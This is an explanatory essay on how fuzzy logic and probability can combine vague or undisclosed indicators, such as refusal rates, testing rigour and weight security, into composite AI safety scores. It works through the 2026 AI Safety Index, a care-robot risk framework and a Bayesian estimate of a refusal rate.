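# Combining vague and unmeasured safety indicators into one score: fuzzy and probabilistic methods

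## What a safety score combines, and what is vague or unmeasured in it

An AI safety index rates how responsibly AI developers build, test and release their systems. The people who compile it collect many indicators about each company and combine them into a single number or letter grade, called a composite score. Each indicator is one measured or judged feature, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy.

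Safety indicators are hard to combine into one score because they differ in kind. Anyone with access to a model can count its refusals, but whether a company tested the model "adequately" is a matter of judgement, and the word has no sharp boundary. The company may also keep secret how well it guards the model against theft. Three mathematical approaches can combine such indicators. Fuzzy logic handles vague categories, probability theory handles uncertain facts, and interval methods carry a range of values through the calculation when nobody knows the correct one. The three can give the same company different scores, and even when the scores match, they mean different things.

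### The AI Safety Index of Summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a current example. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year to make companies' safety practices comparable. For the fourth edition, of July 2026, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains for nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral of France, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

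| Domain | Indicators | One of them | Best and worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Whether independent experts test a model before release | C+ to F |
| Current Harms | 9 | Refusal rate on a benchmark of harmful requests | B- to F |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Whether measurable thresholds trigger specific responses | B- to F |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Whether the company has a credible strategy against catastrophic risks | D+ to F |
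| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | B to F |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its model | B+ to D- |

Seven outside reviewers graded the companies, among them Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each reviewer read the evidence for the domains closest to his or her expertise and gave every company one letter grade per domain. The letters convert to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A and 3.7 for an A- down to 0 for an F. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer who thought external testing more important than bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) could give it more weight. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers'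 grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the domain scores.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. At the bottom, xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. The letter grades appear to be rounded down, since Anthropic was only 0.04 short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, the grade it received in the previous edition. Its grade is now a C on the scorecard but still a C+ in the institute's text.

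The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has another mismatch on existential safety, the domain that covers preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. According to both its running text and its short summary, no company exceeds a C-, but the best grade on the scorecard is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI share. Google DeepMind has a D and the other six companies have an F. The two statements are compatible, but the first would lead most readers to think that at least one company reached a C-. The D+ in the table comes from the scorecard, which is the safer guide because it lists every company's grade.

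The Future of Life Institute is fairly open about the weaknesses of its evidence. Most of it is public, and companies decide what becomes public, so poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice. The institute cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies rarely disclose how they protect their model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), so the institute could not assess this. It looked instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, which is a different question. It also concedes that the index may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture, and that benchmark results give only a lower bound on the harms people actually suffer. It acknowledges too that letting reviewers choose their own weightings can make their assessments less consistent with one another.

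The institute tried to fill some of these gaps with a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies completed it, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Those four also have the four lowest scores. They may have had little to report, or they may have lost marks for not reporting what they had. The scores do not show which, and answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) seems right that the index helps customers compare how vendors govern themselves but does not certify how safely a particular model performs.

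### Four steps behind any composite

Anyone building a composite score chooses the indicators, puts them on one scale, gives each a weight, and combines them using a formula called the aggregation rule.

The choice of indicators limits what the score can measure. The institute added two for 2026, on major safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could change between editions even if its conduct did not. Mistral's complaint about ranking last also concerns the choice of indicators. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, the company said the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, which it releases for anyone to download and modify. The objection has some force where an indicator rewards a developer for keeping its weights private, but less elsewhere. For example, AIR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark hosted by Stanford,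 has 5,694 tests in 314 categories of risk, and a model's score is the share of requests it appropriately refused. Mistral's model scored 0.40, the lowest of the eight models with a result. The highest score, 0.94, belongs to Z.ai, which also releases its weights.

Indicators must be put on one scale before they are combined, and this takes care. A high number is good on AIR-Bench, but the institute also uses a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, where a lower average over six tests is better. One of the six tests concerns dangerous questions in virology, and the grading sheet describes its figure as the rate at which models refuse them. By that description, a high figure would be good, yet it goes into the lower-is-better average unchanged. DeepSeek and Mistral have 100 on this test and Anthropic has 42.3, which suggests that the figures are really the share of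 dangerous questions the model answered. If so, a formula based on the written description would reward models for answering them. The index's reviewers do the conversion in their heads as they read the tables and settle on a letter grade. An expert may well notice such a discrepancy, but the conversion leaves little record, and two experts may do it differently.

The way the institute grouped its indicators affects how much each one counts, even if nobody sets weights. Each domain makes up one sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would account for about 4.2 percent of the total, and each of the ten on information sharing for about 1.7 percent. The reviewers' actual weights are unknown, and some reviewers probably never put theirs into numbers.

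The index uses an ordinary average at both levels. An average allows compensation, meaning that a high value on one indicator offsets a low value on another. In Anthropic's overall grade, for example, its B+ for information sharing offsets its D+ for existential safety. Other rules allow less compensation, and one that counted only a company's worst domain would give Anthropic a D+.

### Vagueness, ignorance and the missing check on the total

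Some of the difficulty in grading comes from vagueness, the lack of a sharp boundary in a term, which remains even when all the facts are known. One of the risk assessment indicators covers elicitation, the techniques testers use to bring out the most dangerous things a model can do, such as giving it tools, allowing it more attempts, or testing a version without its usual refusals. The reviewers' scale for the domain gives a B for "robust" assessments with "good" elicitation and a C for "partial" ones where elicitation is "uneven". Meta disclosed that on one set of hacking challenges its testers measured success over as many as 30 attempts. A reviewer could know every detail of Meta's procedure and still hesitate between the two grades, because the meaning of "robust" doesn't specify how many attempts are enough.

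Ignorance is a lack of knowledge about a definite fact. One such fact, covered by another indicator, is whether a company commissioned independent experts to check its own dangerous-capability evaluations. The grading sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies, but a company could have commissioned a review and kept it private. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless writes in its findings that almost no company secures a genuinely independent review. The inference is reasonable, since a company that had paid for a favourable audit would probably advertise it, but it treats missing documentation as evidence of what companies did. Reviewers disagreed about a similar gap in the evidence on whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there either.

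Many indicators are both vague and unmeasured. If a developer published how it protects its model weights, people could still disagree over whether the protections were adequate. Agreeing in advance on a definition of adequate, such as a fixed list of controls, would settle that disagreement, but outsiders would still need to find out which controls the developer has in place.

Some indicators, and the overall score, also lack ground truth, an independent fact against which they could be checked. A refusal rate has something close to it, because another laboratory can send the model the same requests and count again. The indicator on existential safety strategy has none at present, because the real test of such a strategy would be the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet. The overall score has none either, since no instrument measures the "safety of a company" separately from the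 indicators. Accidents are a poor check on the score because the severe ones that matter most are rare, and the number of milder ones depends on how many people use a product as well as on the developer's care. The record of past incidents is also already among the 37 indicators, so it cannot serve as outside evidence. If another aggregation rule gave Anthropic a score of 2.1 instead of 2.66, no available observation would show which figure was right. People who build safety scores therefore mostly cannot choose between two formulas the way forecasters usually can, by seeing which one predicts better.

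### Membership degree and probability

Both vagueness and ignorance tempt people to write down a number between 0 and 1, and the two numbers are easy to confuse. In ordinary set theory an object either belongs to a set or does not. Fuzzy set theory, which the mathematician and engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, allows belonging to come in degrees. A membership degree is a number from 0 to 1 for how well a case fits a vague category: a man of 1.80 metres might belong to the category "tall" to degree 0.8, and no further measurement of him is going to change that. A probability, in the sense that matters for most of these scores, is a degree of belief from 0 to 1 that a definite proposition is true. (In other contexts it means a frequency, such as the share of prompts that a model refuses in the long run.)

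The computer scientist James Bezdek illustrated the difference between fuzzy membership and probability with a story about two bottles. A traveller who has gone a week in the desert without a drink finds both. The first bottle's label gives its contents a membership of 0.91 in the set of drinkable liquids. The second bottle's label gives a probability of 0.91 that its contents are drinkable. The traveller should choose the first, because its contents closely resemble good drinking water. They may be murky or stale, but they are not poison, which would have a membership near 0. The second bottle very likely holds something fine to drink, but there is a 0.09 chance that its contents are undrinkable and might kill.

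The traveller then opens both bottles and finds beer in the first and hydrochloric acid in the second. The beer's membership in the set of drinkable liquids is still 0.91, because that number described how well the contents fit the category, and the contents have not changed. The probability that the second bottle is drinkable drops from 0.91 to 0. New information about the facts changes a probability, which becomes 0 or 1 once the facts are settled. The membership degree of a known case changes only if people change what they mean by the category.

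Suppose a reviewer gives a company's testing a score of 60 out of 100. The number could be a membership degree of 0.6, meaning that the reviewer knows how the testing went and thinks it fits the description "rigorous" moderately well. Or it could be a probability of 0.6, meaning that the reviewer has a definite standard in mind, such as outside experts examining the final version of the model before its release, and is 60 percent sure that the company met it. A regulator might reasonably accept testing known to be moderately rigorous but not a 40 percent chance that the company missed the standard altogether.

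A reader who has only the 60 cannot tell whether it is a probability or a membership degree, because both run over the same range and few grading forms require reviewers to say which they mean. The reviewer may not have decided either. A reviewer could naturally mark down a decent-looking test programme somewhat because the company's account of it might be incomplete, which would blend the two. Letter grades have the same ambiguity. A C for "partial assessments" looks like a degree, but the index's reviewers worked from claims that nobody had verified, and some of them may have lowered their grades for that reason. One way to find out is to ask the reviewer how the 60 would change if every test log became available. It was a probability if it would go to 0 or 100, and a membership degree if it would stay roughly where it is.

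### A developer with three indicators

An invented case makes it easier to compare methods, since each can work on the same inputs. Suppose that a developer's model refused 460 of 500 harmful test prompts, which is 92 percent, or 92 on a scale from 0 to 100. Reviewers rate the rigour of the developer's testing at 60. The developer has not disclosed how it secures its model weights. The simplest composite is the plain average of the two known indicators:

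(92 + 60) / 2 = 76

This result omits weight security, which affects how much the other figures tell us. A thief who copied the weights could retrain the model until it no longer refused anything, and the 92 would then describe only the version the developer still controls. Leaving weight security out of an equal-weight average also gives the same score as assuming it is 76, the average of the other two indicators. If the true value is lower, the developer gets a higher score by not disclosing it.

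The total of 76 also hides the difference between its two indicators. The refusal rate is a count that a second laboratory could repeat, while the 60 is an opinion that could be either a membership degree or a probability. The total is therefore the mean of a refusal rate and either a degree of fit or a belief, and it is hard to name a real quantity that either mean would measure. A developer that scored 76 on both indicators would also receive the same total, although its testing would be considerably better.

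Real scoreboards drop missing values in the same way, for example in the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers. Alibaba's model has no result for one of the six tests on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, the one on resistance to attackers who try to misuse an AI agent, so its average of 56.32 is the mean of the other five. The models from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all scored between 75 and 91 on the missing test, where lower is better. A score of 80 would have raised Alibaba's average to about 60.3, moving it from slightly ahead of Google DeepMind's 57.7 to level with DeepSeek's 60.2.

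The table gives Google's model an overall score of 0.87 on HELM Safety, a suite of five tests from Stanford, but that is the mean of only four of them. On the other test, a set of multiple-choice questions about social discrimination, the model's accuracy is listed as 0.00. Including that result would lower the overall score to 0.70. Even blind guessing should get some multiple-choice questions right, so the zero probably comes from a technical fault, and there may have been good reason to leave it out. But xAI's model also has 0.87, from all five tests, and the two averages don't show this difference.

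## How fuzzy logic turns vague ratings into a score

A fuzzy scoring system translates each indicator into words such as "strong" and "weak", applies if-then rules written in those words, and converts the outcome back into a number. The designer can use the rules to state how the indicators should interact, for instance that good refusals do not make up for weak testing. For the invented developer, with a refusal rate of 92 and a testing rating of 60, one simple pair of rules gives a score of 42, far below the two indicators' average of 76.

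### From numbers to words

The words are the values of a linguistic variable. Cornelissen, van den Berg and colleagues (2002), in *Eliciting Expert Knowledge for Fuzzy Evaluation of Agricultural Production Systems*, build one for the welfare of laying hens. Their variable is stocking density, measured in hens per square metre, and its values are "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Each word has a membership function, a formula that converts the measured density into a membership degree. As density rises, membership in "acceptable" falls gradually from 1 to 0, so no single extra hen makes the density unacceptable.

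A common shape for a membership function is a triangle. Membership begins at a, peaks at b and ends at c:

μ(x) = max(0, min((x − a) / (b − a), (c − x) / (c − b)))

The first fraction gives the rising side of the triangle and the second gives the falling side. The minimum takes the lower of the two, and the outer maximum keeps the result from going below 0. If "medium" has its corners at 3, 5 and 7, a value of 4 lies halfway up the rising side and is medium to degree 0.5.

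Half a triangle is enough for the invented developer, rising from 50 to a peak at 100:

strong(x) = (x − 50) / 50 and weak(x) = 1 − strong(x)

Any value below 50 is strong to degree 0. The refusal rate of 92 is then 0.84 strong and 0.16 weak, and the testing rating of 60 is 0.20 strong and 0.80 weak. The calculation omits weight security because a membership function needs a value and the developer has not disclosed one.

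### Rules and the score of 42

Suppose the designer writes two rules:

- Rule 1: if refusal is strong and testing is strong, the score is 90.
- Rule 2: if refusal is weak or testing is weak, the score is 30.

Both rules apply at once, each to the degree that its condition holds, which is called its firing strength. The usual choice is to take the minimum of the degrees for "and" and the maximum for "or". Rule 1 then fires at min(0.84, 0.20) = 0.20 and rule 2 at max(0.16, 0.80) = 0.80. The score is the average of the two outputs, weighted by firing strength:

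(0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 30) / (0.20 + 0.80) = 42

Some designers instead multiply the degrees for "and" and use the probabilistic sum, a + b − ab, for "or". The firing strengths become 0.168 and 0.832, and the score is about 40, compared with 42 using minimum and maximum. With minimum and maximum, only the weaker indicator counts, so the developer's refusal rate could fall from 92 to 61 without changing the score. With the product and probabilistic sum, the same fall would lower the score to about 33.

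This calculation follows the method of the engineer Michio Sugeno, in which the conclusion of a rule is a number or a formula. In the older method of Ebrahim Mamdani the conclusion is another vague word, such as "high", with its own membership function over the scale of possible scores. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025), which rates how wisely people reason from five component scores, uses this method. The system cuts off the top of each conclusion's membership function at the firing strength of the rule. It then overlays the clipped shapes, keeps the higher one at every point, and has to reduce the combined shape to one number, a step called defuzzification. The usual way is to take the centroid, the centre of the shape's area:

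centroid = Σ μ(y) × y / Σ μ(y), summed over points y on the scale

Mamdani's method also requires the designer to choose the width of the output words. If "high" is a triangle from 80 to 100 and "low" is one from 20 to 40, their peaks are still at 90 and 30. Clipping them at 0.20 and 0.80 leaves areas of 3.6 and 9.6, so the centroid is (3.6 × 90 + 9.6 × 30) / 13.2, or about 46. If the designer widens "low" to run from 0 to 60, the score drops to about 37, although the evidence, the rules and the peaks are the same.

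A nine-point difference can matter when a decision depends on the score. *PPaaS* (Chamikara, Bertok and colleagues, 2020) combines the privacy, attack resistance and usefulness of an altered dataset into a "fuzzy index". The software releases the data only if the index reaches a set threshold. Otherwise it keeps trying other alterations, up to a limit that the user sets.

### Why the score is so far below the average

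Most of the gap between 42 and 76 comes from the rules, not the fuzziness. Under the same rules without fuzziness, where "strong" simply means 75 or more, the developer's testing is weak, rule 2 applies in full and the score is 30. Graded membership therefore raised the score from 30 to 42, closer to the average.

The opposite experiment keeps the membership functions and changes the rules. Suppose each indicator has its own pair of rules, with strong giving 100 and weak giving 50. The weighted average of the four outputs is:

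(0.84 × 100 + 0.16 × 50 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 50) / 2 = 76

This equals the plain average. If one strong indicator were enough for a score of 90, and a score of 30 required both indicators to be weak, the developer would get about 80.

With minimum and maximum, the original system's score is simply 1.2 times the lower indicator, minus 30, as long as both indicators lie between 50 and 100. A company that wanted to know why it scored 42 would probably find this formula more helpful than the fuzzy version.

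*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for rating AI agents, penalises serious weaknesses without fuzzy sets. Its trust score is a weighted sum of ten component scores, but it is capped at 30 if security, or either of two other critical components, scores 29.9 or less. An agent with 95 on nine components and 29.9 on security therefore gets 30. With 30 on security, the cap would not apply, and the agent would get 88.5 if the ten weights were equal (they are not). A jump of more than 58 points for a tenth of a point on one component is hard to defend. Fuzzy membership would spread the change over a range of security scores, and this gradual change is its real contribution to scoring. In the invented case, each extra point for testing adds 1.2 to the score as long as testing is the weaker indicator, whereas the sharp boundary at 75 would add all 60 points at once.

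A small set of rules in plain words is also easy to inspect. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) uses a Mamdani system with two inputs, a similarity score and a margin, to help decide which studies belong in a review. Each input has three words, so nine rules cover every combination. A reader can see that a high similarity score leads to acceptance whatever the margin, and can object to that rule. But each added input triples the number of combinations. With three words each, the 37 indicators of the AI Safety Index would need about 4.5 × 10^17 rules. Combining the indicators within each of the six domains first would still leave 729 rules for the final step, so a designer would have to write fewer rules and make sure they leave no important gaps.

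### How experts supply the membership functions

The line from 50 to 100 in the example was arbitrary. If "strong" began at 40, the testing rating of 60 would be 0.33 strong and the developer would score 50. If it began at 60, the score would be 30. Researchers usually try to decide where to draw such lines by asking people. *Methods for the Construction of Membership Functions* (Sancho-Royo and Verdegay, 1999) describes six ways to do this.

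In direct rating, an expert rates how well the word fits a case, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. In polling, many people say whether the word fits, and the share who say yes becomes the membership degree. In interval estimation, the expert gives a range, such as the ages between which a person is young. In reverse rating, the expert is given a membership degree and names a case that matches it. Experts can also assign degrees along the whole scale at once, often using a graph. In pairwise comparison, they say which of two cases fits the word better and by how much. This suits people who know nothing about fuzzy sets, but it takes many comparisons and the answers may contradict one another. *Building Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Membership Function* (2025) uses a deck of cards to make such comparisons more concrete. The expert puts blank cards between two cases to show how far apart their memberships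 are.

The choice of method affects what the number means. Suppose ten reviewers all consider a company's testing fairly rigorous. Direct rating, which measures how well the word fits, might give it a membership of 0.7. Polling would give it 1, because it measures how many people would use the word and all ten would say yes. *Measurement of Membership Functions* stresses that different interpretations of membership call for different methods. Chameau and Santamarina (1987), in *Membership Functions I*, tried four methods with 22 professors and graduate students and reported advantages and limitations for each.

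Methods based on intervals leave further choices to the analyst. *Measuring agreement on linguistic expressions in medical treatment scenarios* (2020) uses an approach in which a value's membership depends on how many people's intervals contain it. If seven of ten reviewers include a rating of 80 in their range for "strong", then 80 has a membership of 0.7 in "strong". According to *An Interval Type-2 Version of Bayes Theorem* (2025), researchers who build membership functions from surveys typically remove "bad" intervals first. This removes careless answers but may also discard honest disagreement about the word, which is part of what the function should represent.

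Cornelissen and colleagues call membership functions both the strongest and the weakest point of fuzzy models. The functions connect a measurement to a word that people understand, but critics often find their construction too subjective. Cornelissen and colleagues propose publishing the criteria for choosing experts, such as years of experience or number of publications. They accept that complete impartiality is difficult, and that scientists may judge the same hen house differently from farmers. A safety index would have a similar problem, since company engineers and outside critics may disagree, but publishing the criteria would at least let readers see whose idea of "strong" the index used.

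Others have tried to do this step without experts. Di Nardo and Simone (2019), in *A Model-Based Fuzzy Analysis of Questionnaires*, argue that fuzzy methods depend so much on subjective choices that their conclusions are hard to reproduce. They instead calculate membership from the distribution of the answers. *Fuzzy Reasoning Chain (FRC)* (2025) gets the degrees from a language model, which reads a text and returns a number for how positive or negative it is. This removes the need for hand-made functions, but the result depends on the prompt and the choice of model.

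Vague ratings are harder to turn into a score when they don't describe a measured quantity. A refusal rate is measured, but testing rigour is closer to "quality" or "comfort". For such attributes, Sancho-Royo and Verdegay warn that a membership function may not exist. People's comparisons must first satisfy certain conditions. For instance, if they judge company A's testing at least as rigorous as B's, and B's at least as rigorous as C's, they must not rank C above A. Even then, the comparisons establish only an order, and a weighted average also requires knowing how the differences between cases compare in size. Squaring every degree of "strong", for example, would preserve the order but change the developer's score from 42 to about 32.

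In the invented case, the 60 is already a judgement, and the formula for "strong" adds a second one. If the reviewers meant the 60 as a membership degree, the second step is a mistake. Rule 1 should then fire at 0.6 and rule 2 at 0.4, which gives a score of 66. This reading raises the developer's score by 24 points, while the choice between minimum and product makes a difference of only 2. Finding out what the reviewers meant by their ratings is therefore more important than refining the fuzzy logic.

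### Fuzzy comprehensive evaluation

Fuzzy comprehensive evaluation is a related method that needs no if-then rules. *One for All* (2025), which tests language models on decisions such as rating suppliers, describes it as a way to turn qualitative evaluations into quantitative ones. The evaluator chooses a few grades, gives each indicator a weight, and records how far each indicator belongs to each grade. These memberships form a matrix R with one row per indicator. Multiplying the vector of weights W by the matrix gives the overall membership in each grade:

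B = W × R

The memberships often come from a vote. In *A Fuzzy Post-project Evaluation Approach for Security Video Surveillance System* (2021), fifteen consultants each chose a grade for every indicator, but the evaluators used the answers of only ten, picked at random. The membership in a grade was the share of those ten who had chosen it. If five of the fifteen had chosen "good", the membership in "good" could have been anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on which ten were picked.

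Suppose the invented developer is graded good, fair or poor, worth 100, 60 and 20 points. Two of ten reviewers call its testing good, six call it fair and two call it poor, which averages to its rating of 60. Its refusal rate of 92 is four fifths of the way from fair to good, so it counts as 0.8 good and 0.2 fair. The two indicators have equal weights.

| | Weight | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
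| Refusal rate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Testing rigour | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Overall | | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Converting the bottom row into points gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 76. This matches the plain average because multiplying by the weights averages the indicators one grade at a time. Strong refusals therefore offset weak testing as much as before. Some versions use minimum and maximum instead of multiplication and addition. Here they would give memberships of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which give a score of 70 once scaled to add up to 1.

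The bottom row contains more information than the score of 76. A second developer that scored 76 on both indicators would be 0.4 good, 0.6 fair and 0 poor, so its row would differ from the first developer's. But evaluators who report only the grade with the highest membership would call the first developer "good" and the second "fair", even though the second did better on testing.

### A risk score for a care robot

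*ff4ERA* (2025) is a detailed attempt to use fuzzy scoring in AI ethics. Its designers, computer scientists at the universities of Bari and L'Aquila, want artificial agents to weigh several ethical risks before they act. In their test case, a care robot brings medicine to a patient at home, the patient refuses it, and the robot must decide whether to try again. The system scores three risks: physical harm, violation of the patient's autonomy, and loss of trust.

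The fuzzy module in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) first calculates a level for each risk. The inputs are ratings from 1 to 10, such as 8 for the severity of the patient's condition and 9 for body temperature. Triangular functions translate these ratings into low, medium and high, and Mamdani rules combine them. For example, one rule makes physical harm high if severity, blood pressure or temperature is high. The centroid of the rules' combined output then gives the risk level as a percentage.

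The next number in the score is a certainty factor, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how confident the experts are in the rule and its inputs. For the physical harm rule, the system takes the highest degree of belief among the three conditions, 0.79, and multiplies it by a confidence of 0.8 in the rule, which gives 0.632. The third number is a weight, which comes from verbal comparisons of the risks in pairs. The designers assumed that a single expert makes these comparisons. The final score is the product of all three numbers.

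| Risk | Risk level | Certainty | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 28.25 |
| Violation of autonomy | 25 | 0.648 | 0.282 | 4.57 |
| Loss of trust | 65 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 4.95 |

The designers conclude that the robot should give priority to preventing physical harm.

Multiplying by certainty can make poorly understood risks look small. If the experts' certainty about physical harm fell to 0.3, the score would drop from 28.25 to about 13, even though the estimated danger was the same. In the autonomy score, the certainty factor belongs to the conclusion that the violation is low, so the score rises as the experts become surer that the risk is low. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* avoids these problems by reporting a value and the confidence in it as a pair, called a Z-number.

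Some of the numbers in the worked case are also wrong. The printed result for autonomy has a membership of 0.25 in medium and 0.50 in high, but the centroid of that shape lies above 50, so it cannot be 25. Applying the published rules by hand gives a membership of 0.5 in low and zero in medium and high, for a risk level of about 19. For the weights, the designers calculate a consistency ratio of 0.69, far over their own limit of 0.10, declare the expert's comparisons inconsistent and use them anyway. But their calculation contains a multiplication error. The correct ratio is about 0.03, so the comparisons were consistent enough to use. None of these errors changes the ranking of physical harm as the main risk, but they show that mistakes can go unnoticed in a long calculation even when every step is published.

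The rules also have gaps. Dyoub and Lisi propose a formal check for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules, which is useful for any rule-based score. Yet a patient rated 2 for severity and 4 each for mental state, blood pressure and temperature triggers none of the three physical harm rules in *ff4ERA*. The combined shape is then empty, so the centroid formula divides zero by zero.

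### What the sensitivity analysis can validate

*ff4ERA* presents sensitivity analysis as validation of its framework. One test added random noise to the expert's comparisons 500 times, and physical harm always kept the largest weight. This suggests that small errors in the comparisons wouldn't change which risk gets the most weight, but another expert might have ranked the risks differently.

Their main test is a Sobol analysis, which varies all the inputs at once and measures how much of the variation in the score comes from each. The first-order index is the share that an input causes by itself, and the total index adds its interactions with other inputs. The abstract reports a "dominant influence" of expert-set weights and certainty factors, and the discussion puts their combined share at more than 60 percent. The published indices for physical harm do not bear this out:

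| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty factor | 0.255 | 0.278 |
| Weight | 0.161 | 0.186 |
| Blood pressure | 0.122 | 0.267 |
| Severity | 0.105 | 0.302 |
| Body temperature | 0.104 | 0.262 |
| Mental state | 0.005 | 0.024 |

The certainty factor and the weight have the highest first-order indices, but together they account for about 42 percent of the variation. When interactions are included, severity matters most and the weight ranks fifth. The weight's total index is 0.376 in the running text, twice the figure in the table.

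Even if the expert inputs clearly dominated the score, that would not show that the framework works. The score is a product, so its weight and certainty factor must influence it, by amounts that depend on the ranges the designers tried. They varied certainty from 0.5 to 1 and the weight from 0.4 to 0.7. In a product of independent factors, each factor's first-order index is proportional to the square of its relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For these ranges, certainty should count about 1.5 times as much as the weight, and in the table it counts 1.6 times as much. If the designers had varied the weight from 0.2 to 0.9, it would have counted more than three times as much as certainty. These results therefore mostly reflect the choice of ranges. The analysis helps identify which inputs need the most care, but it includes no comparison of the scores with anything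 outside the model, such as the judgement of experienced nurses. A nurse might also consider it a defect if the experts' settings mattered more than the patient's condition.

The framework violates one of its designers' own requirements, that an increase in any input should increase the score. When they raised severity from 1 to 10 and held everything else constant, the score for physical harm dipped before it rose. The patient's temperature already makes physical harm high to degree 0.75. A medium severity triggers an additional rule whose conclusion is "medium", which adds area in the middle of the scale and pulls the centroid down. The designers explain the dip and suggest reshaping the membership functions to remove it, but they still list this requirement among the properties that the analysis confirmed. In a safety index, the same fault would let a company improve its score by doing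 worse on an indicator.

### Fuzzy evaluation of language models

Researchers have also begun to apply fuzzy methods to language models. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) uses the kind of pairwise comparison that *ff4ERA* uses for its weights. *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to act as the judge in clinical evaluation, using four vague criteria: professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction. The model's accuracy against human judges was 82 to 84 percent on each criterion, and it beat a baseline that always chose the most common category.

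This is stronger evidence than a sensitivity analysis, because the human judgements come from outside the model and could have differed from its output. They show that the model applies a word like "professional" much as those judges do. A safety index could use the same check on a membership function for "rigorous testing", with a second group of experts grading companies the first group had not seen. Agreement would support the function, but it would not show whether the rules that turn 0.84 and 0.20 into 42 are right.

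## How probability turns uncertain indicators into a score

A probabilistic score is the probability that a developer meets one or more definite requirements. In a simple version, the invented developer scores 0.372, the probability that its model refuses at least 90 percent of harmful requests and its testing would also pass an audit. Most of the work comes before the calculation, in replacing "rigorous testing" with a statement that is either true or false, a step that fuzzy methods omit.

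### Replacing a vague word with a definite proposition

A probability that testing is "rigorous" is meaningful only if someone has decided what would make that true. Decision analysts check whether a statement is definite enough with the clarity test, which Ronald Howard of Stanford University discussed in *Decision Analysis* (1988). A statement passes if an imaginary clairvoyant, who knows every past and future event and measurement but has no judgement of her own, could tell whether it is true without asking what it means. "Testing is rigorous" fails because she could list every test the developer ran but could not tell whether they amount to rigour. One possible replacement is "an auditor applying standard S would pass the testing programme", where S is a published list of requirements.

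The statement about the auditor still needs work, because there may be no audit for the clairvoyant to look up, and two auditors might apply S differently. A better version would name the auditing firm, the edition of S, the version of the model and a date. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) contains a checklist for this kind of editing, written as instructions to a language model that screens questions for a forecasting tournament. It covers whether a question defines all its key terms, gives a year and time zone for its deadline, and states whether a cut-off of 50 percent includes exactly 50 percent.

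Sharpening a statement can change what it is about. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) applies the clarity test to "it will rain at Stanford next Monday". In the sharpened version, most of the people in the campus coffee house at 9 pm who are willing to vote will say that it rained somewhere on campus between sunrise and sunset. The clairvoyant can settle this, but it is now about the voters' opinions. The auditor's verdict is likewise a stand-in for rigour, because a developer could satisfy every item in S and still miss a danger that its writers did not foresee.

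The sharp version also ignores differences of degree. A developer that misses one requirement of S fails, just like one that never tests anything. Using several standards recovers some of the difference. If experts give the programme a 0.90 probability of passing a basic standard, 0.40 of passing S and 0.10 of passing a stricter one, readers can see roughly where it stands. But somebody has to choose and defend the boundary for each standard. The advantage of the sharp version is that experts who disagree are disagreeing about the same event, and after the audit a scoring rule (a formula that grades probabilities once the truth is known) can show whose estimate was better.

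### What 460 refusals out of 500 show

The refusal indicator needs a definite proposition too, such as "the model's true refusal rate is at least 0.90". The true rate, θ, is the share that the model would refuse of all the requests from which the testers drew their 500. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed result:

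density of θ ∝ θ^460 × (1 − θ)^40

This is a beta distribution, written Beta(461, 41). Each parameter is a count from the test plus 1 from the uniform prior. The mean is 461/502, or 0.918, and 95 percent of the probability lies between about 0.89 and 0.94. The probability that θ is at least 0.90 is about 0.93.

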